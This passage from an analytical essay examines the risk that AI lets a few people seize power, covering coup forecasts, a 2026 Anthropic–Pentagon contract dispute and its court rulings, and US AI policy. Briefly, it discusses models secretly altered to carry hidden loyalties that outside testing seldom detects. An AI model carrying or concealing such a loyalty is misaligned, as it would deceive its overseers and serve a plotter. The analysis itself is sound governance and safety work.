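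The pseudonymous writer nonplus published a more detailed forecast in November 2026, with a probability for each of several routes. It gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future if superintelligence arrives this century and researchers solve alignment. The estimate combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into parts can expose inconsistencies, but it adds no new data. The ranges are wide, as nonplus acknowledges.

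One of the two largest routes is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI. Its ruler would have few domestic checks to remove, so this route need not involve a coup. It also seems open to very few countries. Gunitsky points out that most autocracies can't build frontier systems and will have to rent them from abroad. For instance, OpenAI and Oracle will operate Abu Dhabi's giant new data centre. Even in China, private companies such as DeepSeek and Baidu build the leading models, so the ruler would first have to secure their cooperation.

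In the other large route, a democratic head of government joins forces with a leading AI company. A company's main obstacle is its own government, which is why nonplus rates company routes lower, but that obstacle largely disappears if the head of government is part of the plot. The head of government, in turn, gets the best AI without having to build it or seize it publicly. This complicates the case for a public-private partnership over nationalisation, because a partnership with one company would bring together the two people this route requires. A president working with several companies, however, would have to recruit them all or exclude some from the plot.

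The joint route also makes it hard to compare companies with heads of government. Heads of government are involved in most of the 23% risk, or more than 11.5 percentage points, while routes involving a company leader add up to about 8%. It is unclear from nonplus's summary whether the 8% includes joint plots. If it does, company leaders are involved in about a third of the risk, their share overlaps with that of heads of government, and companies acting alone account for less than 8%. If the 8% covers only companies acting alone, heads of government are involved in at most the other 15 points. Adding joint plots would then bring company leaders' share above 8 points, and it could even exceed that of heads of government. On either reading, heads of government are involved in more of the risk than companies acting alone.

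### What the conditions do to the numbers

These scenarios' contribution to the overall risk is 23% multiplied by the probability that both of nonplus's conditions hold. The following probabilities are only illustrative. Someone who thinks superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and that researchers would then have a 75% chance of solving alignment, would put the chance of both at 60% and the risk at about 14% (0.23 × 0.60). A more doubtful person might put the two chances at 50% and 40%, which gives a 20% chance of both and a risk of less than 5% (0.23 × 0.20). Two people who accept every step of nonplus's reasoning could therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of three.

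Both products cover only part of the total risk of a coup, because they exclude cases that don't meet nonplus's conditions. For example, a president might seize power with obedient AI that fell well short of superintelligence, or a plotter might succeed for a while with AI that later turned on him.

The results also can't confirm or contradict Davidson's 10% estimate, because it covers 30 years, while nonplus assumes only that superintelligence arrives at some point this century. The outcomes differ too, since a coup in one country might leave the rest of the world independent, and an autocracy could come to dominate the world without a coup.

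### Company heads or heads of state?

Some researchers worry mostly about the head of an AI company taking over, and others about a head of state, according to Hadshar's *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post introducing the 80,000 Hours article on power concentration. Aschenbrenner's warning about chief executives fits the first view, and nonplus's estimates fit the second.

Much depends on whether a government would recognise the danger from a company and act in time, as nonplus thinks it could. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which it might not. Elections continue, and the candidate who offers voters the most generous material benefits wins. People accept this because they are getting rich. A handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Because no one seizes power by force, there may never be a moment when the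 government feels it has to intervene.

A 2026 Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) survey of 350 experts gives this worry some support. Almost 70% believed that frontier AI companies would be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035, and 75% expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state. One of their main concerns was regulatory capture, in which companies gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. But a company with enough leverage to weaken a bill in the legislature may still be unable to stop the police from entering its data centres. The survey therefore gives a reason to doubt that governments will act in time, but it does not show that companies could defeat a government that did.

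### The missing comparison

Davidson's 10% and nonplus's 23% each average over futures with and without a national project, so neither forecast isolates the project's effect on the risk. That would take a separate probability for each case. If there is an even chance that a country creates such a project, an overall risk of 10% is consistent with a risk of 15% with the project and 5% without it, or with the reverse.

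Separate estimates of the risk of a coup with and without a national project also wouldn't show whether the project raises that risk. Governments are most likely to centralise AI development in a crisis, and crises make coups more likely. A forecaster could therefore expect more coups in countries with national projects without thinking that the projects cause them.

nonplus's breakdown by route helps somewhat, because it shows where a project might matter. Merging American companies could make it harder for an autocracy to overtake the democracies, or it could provoke the autocracy to move faster. It would leave fewer company leaders able to act alone, but it would also give the head of government what he would otherwise have needed a corporate partner to obtain. The balance could tip either way on small differences in judgement. As an illustration, take the reading on which companies acting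 alone account for 8 points and heads of government for 15. If a national project halved the first risk and raised the second by a third, the total would rise by one point. If it raised the second by only a fifth, the total would fall by one point.

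## What governments and AI companies did in 2025 and 2026

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Two years later the United States still had several competing developers, and the government bought AI from them instead of merging them. Recent events therefore can't show what a national project would do, but they give some evidence on four narrower questions: how many independent frontier projects remain, who can command their systems, who outside that chain of command can see how the systems are used, and whether a supplier can refuse the government's terms. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon publicly tested the last question.

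### Two restrictions in a contract

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used a version built for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the terms. The department could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits caused no trouble at first. The department gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

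In autumn 2025, while discussing a new deployment, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include the phrase "any lawful use".

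The two restrictions cover much of what a president would want for a coup, namely weapons without crews and close surveillance of opponents. But they were only contract terms. Anthropic hands over a finished model and can't see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The government version scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores, so it might never have found out if officials had broken the terms.

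### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the undisputed account of Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If the company still refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that bars a company from sensitive military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who later ruled on the case in California, pointed out that using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security rather than a threat to it.

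Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it up to six months. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

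The formal paperwork came afterwards, with a four-page memorandum by Michael on 2 March and a determination signed by Hegseth on 3 March. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" through the press. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that he thought they were "very close".

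### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the description. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had not given it a chance to respond before acting. She rejected the claim that the president had exceeded his powers, and left the department free to choose another supplier.

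By then the government had changed its account of the danger. In March, Michael had warned that Anthropic might interfere during an operation. The government later conceded that real-time access was not its true concern and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version before delivering it.

The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which alone hears challenges under a broader procurement law of 2018. On 25 September it ruled for the government, two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news account of the opinion, explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function. The majority did not require a bad motive, because it read the law as concerned with a supplier's conduct, whatever the reasons behind it. Anthropic said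 that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using an old one forever.

The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the law before her. But they also disagreed about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. Lin was less convinced by that explanation, because Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without complaint and the designation papers cited the company's statements to the press.

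On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse's reason was that the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands and keeps Claude out of the department's systems, including those its contractors run. Lin's judgment blocks the government-wide ban and the order for other companies to cut ties with Anthropic.

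### A check on the state, or a company's veto?

Hegseth described the dispute as an attempt by "unelected tech executives" to seize a veto over the armed forces. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the case more soberly. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that the army can't plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. The government could also point to two incidents. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic had proposed that the department call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court connected this with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro,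 on 3 January.

Neither incident shows the company controlling an operation. Amodei told the department before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to the use in question, and Michael identified no step that anyone at Anthropic took to stop it. According to *anthropic vs dow 6 the court rules*, a LessWrong post on the litigation, the company's head of policy swore that Anthropic had offered a clause disclaiming any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Still, a supplier that must approve exceptions during a war has some power over the war.

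The opposite reading is that Anthropic acted as a check should. It stated its limits in advance, and when the customer no longer wanted them, it offered to help move the work to someone else. Under an "all lawful uses" standard, the executive branch would be the first judge of what is lawful, which is what people would be arguing about in a constitutional crisis. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, thought Congress had aimed the 2018 law at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of terms the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing and being called a threat to national security.

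The second reading fits the government's conduct better. A department that only wanted a more flexible supplier could have changed suppliers, as Lin said it was free to do, without telling unrelated companies to stop trading with Anthropic. But the government's argument about elected authority would be much stronger against a supplier with no rivals. If one company made all the capable AI, the army could use it only on that company's terms.

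The department's fallback worry, that an AI company could secretly alter a model before delivering it, deserves more attention than it got in the dispute. Such a change would be the first step in a secret-loyalty plot. Lin noted that the government had not explained why its own tests of each new version would miss it. One possible explanation is that outside testers seldom detect secret loyalties, as Lamerton and Roger found. But the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On that view, replacing one supplier with another would not reduce the danger, and the remedy would be access to every supplier's training data.

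### What refusal cost, and what it achieved

Within hours of the department's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon, according to a news article in the court record. In a leaked memorandum, Amodei dismissed the protections reportedly included in that deal as "safety theater". Competition protects against a coup in other ways, but here it made a refusal easier to get around. One company's refusal may keep a president from using its models, but it limits what he can do only if the other capable developers also refuse, or if the best developer refuses and is far ahead of the rest.

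Refusing also exposed Anthropic to large losses. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients, and multiple billions of dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers asked about the consequences of dealing with it. The government replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that the company was still speaking freely. Lin said this was because she had blocked the measures.

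Other suppliers have to plan for the ruling against Anthropic. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the 2018 law, as now interpreted, is a potentially coercive procurement tool. Its members sell to the government, so it has an interest in a narrow reading of the law. Even so, a company that watched this dispute would have good reason to accept "all lawful uses" without arguing.

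The US government also found it hard to do without Anthropic. In April 2026, while the ban and the lawsuits were under way, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. According to news reports, the National Security Agency was starting to use it. A supplier with a better product than its rivals can apparently survive a dispute with the government, which is more reassuring if the danger comes from a president than if it comes from the supplier.

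### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Within a week of the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. An accompanying executive order directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which here means AI in general, regardless of its abilities.

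In early October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a team of four led by Jay Clayton that will coordinate Washington's work on AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. Trump's announcement said the team would coordinate consumers, AI companies, the government and religious groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments*.

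The Accord and the Force do not centralise AI development. The companies that signed remain separate and still train their own models, and coordinating policy falls far short of controlling anyone's systems. The two measures also do little to check power, because the president created both without legislation and courts can't enforce the companies' voluntary promises.

The word "voluntary" may also mislead. A company might sign because it agrees, or because it saw the government try, in the same year, to cut Anthropic off from much of its business for declining a contract term. A small team in regular contact with both the White House and the developers could help officials notice when one company is pulling dangerously far ahead. It would also give a president and a chief executive more opportunities to reach a private understanding, which is how one of the two most likely routes in nonplus's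 forecast begins.

### Shares and votes

Some supporters of public ownership want the state to take shares in AI companies, the "soft" nationalisation that Thierer argued against in 2026. The state's control over the AI systems would depend on the shares' voting rights. Without votes, the government would receive part of the profits but have no say in how a company trained its models or who could use them.

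If the government instead held a controlling vote at every developer, it could direct all of the country's projects even though they would remain formally separate. Supporters of public stakes who worry about coups would do better to ask for inspection rights and a share of profits rather than voting rights.

### How quickly the checks worked

The Anthropic dispute is the best record so far of how American institutions respond when a president gives a sweeping order about AI. The agencies that handle federal personnel and procurement obeyed on the day of Trump's post by cutting off Claude, and others followed within days. Judge Lin issued her first order 27 days after the post and her final judgment after six months. The appeals were still under way after nine months.

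Though slow, the courts did check the government, which complied with Lin's order for more than five months while it fought the case. People outside the courts also took some risks. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of court cases, lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former judges, former heads of the armed services, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. The only brief it lists for the government is Thayer's.

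The D.C. Circuit's decision in April is more worrying. The court refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict". A plotter would find it easiest to justify unusual powers during a war, which is also when courts have often deferred to the executive, though there are sensible reasons for that deference.

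The dispute is not evidence that a coup has become more likely. Nobody involved tried to seize power. A department can want unrestricted software for ordinary reasons, such as avoiding contract renegotiations during a war, and Lin's findings concern retaliation against a critic, which governments have committed many times without going on to overthrow the constitution. The dispute is also a single, unusual case, because Anthropic refused publicly and then sued. A supplier that gives in privately leaves no court record, so the cases in which suppliers fail to act as a check are the hardest to count.
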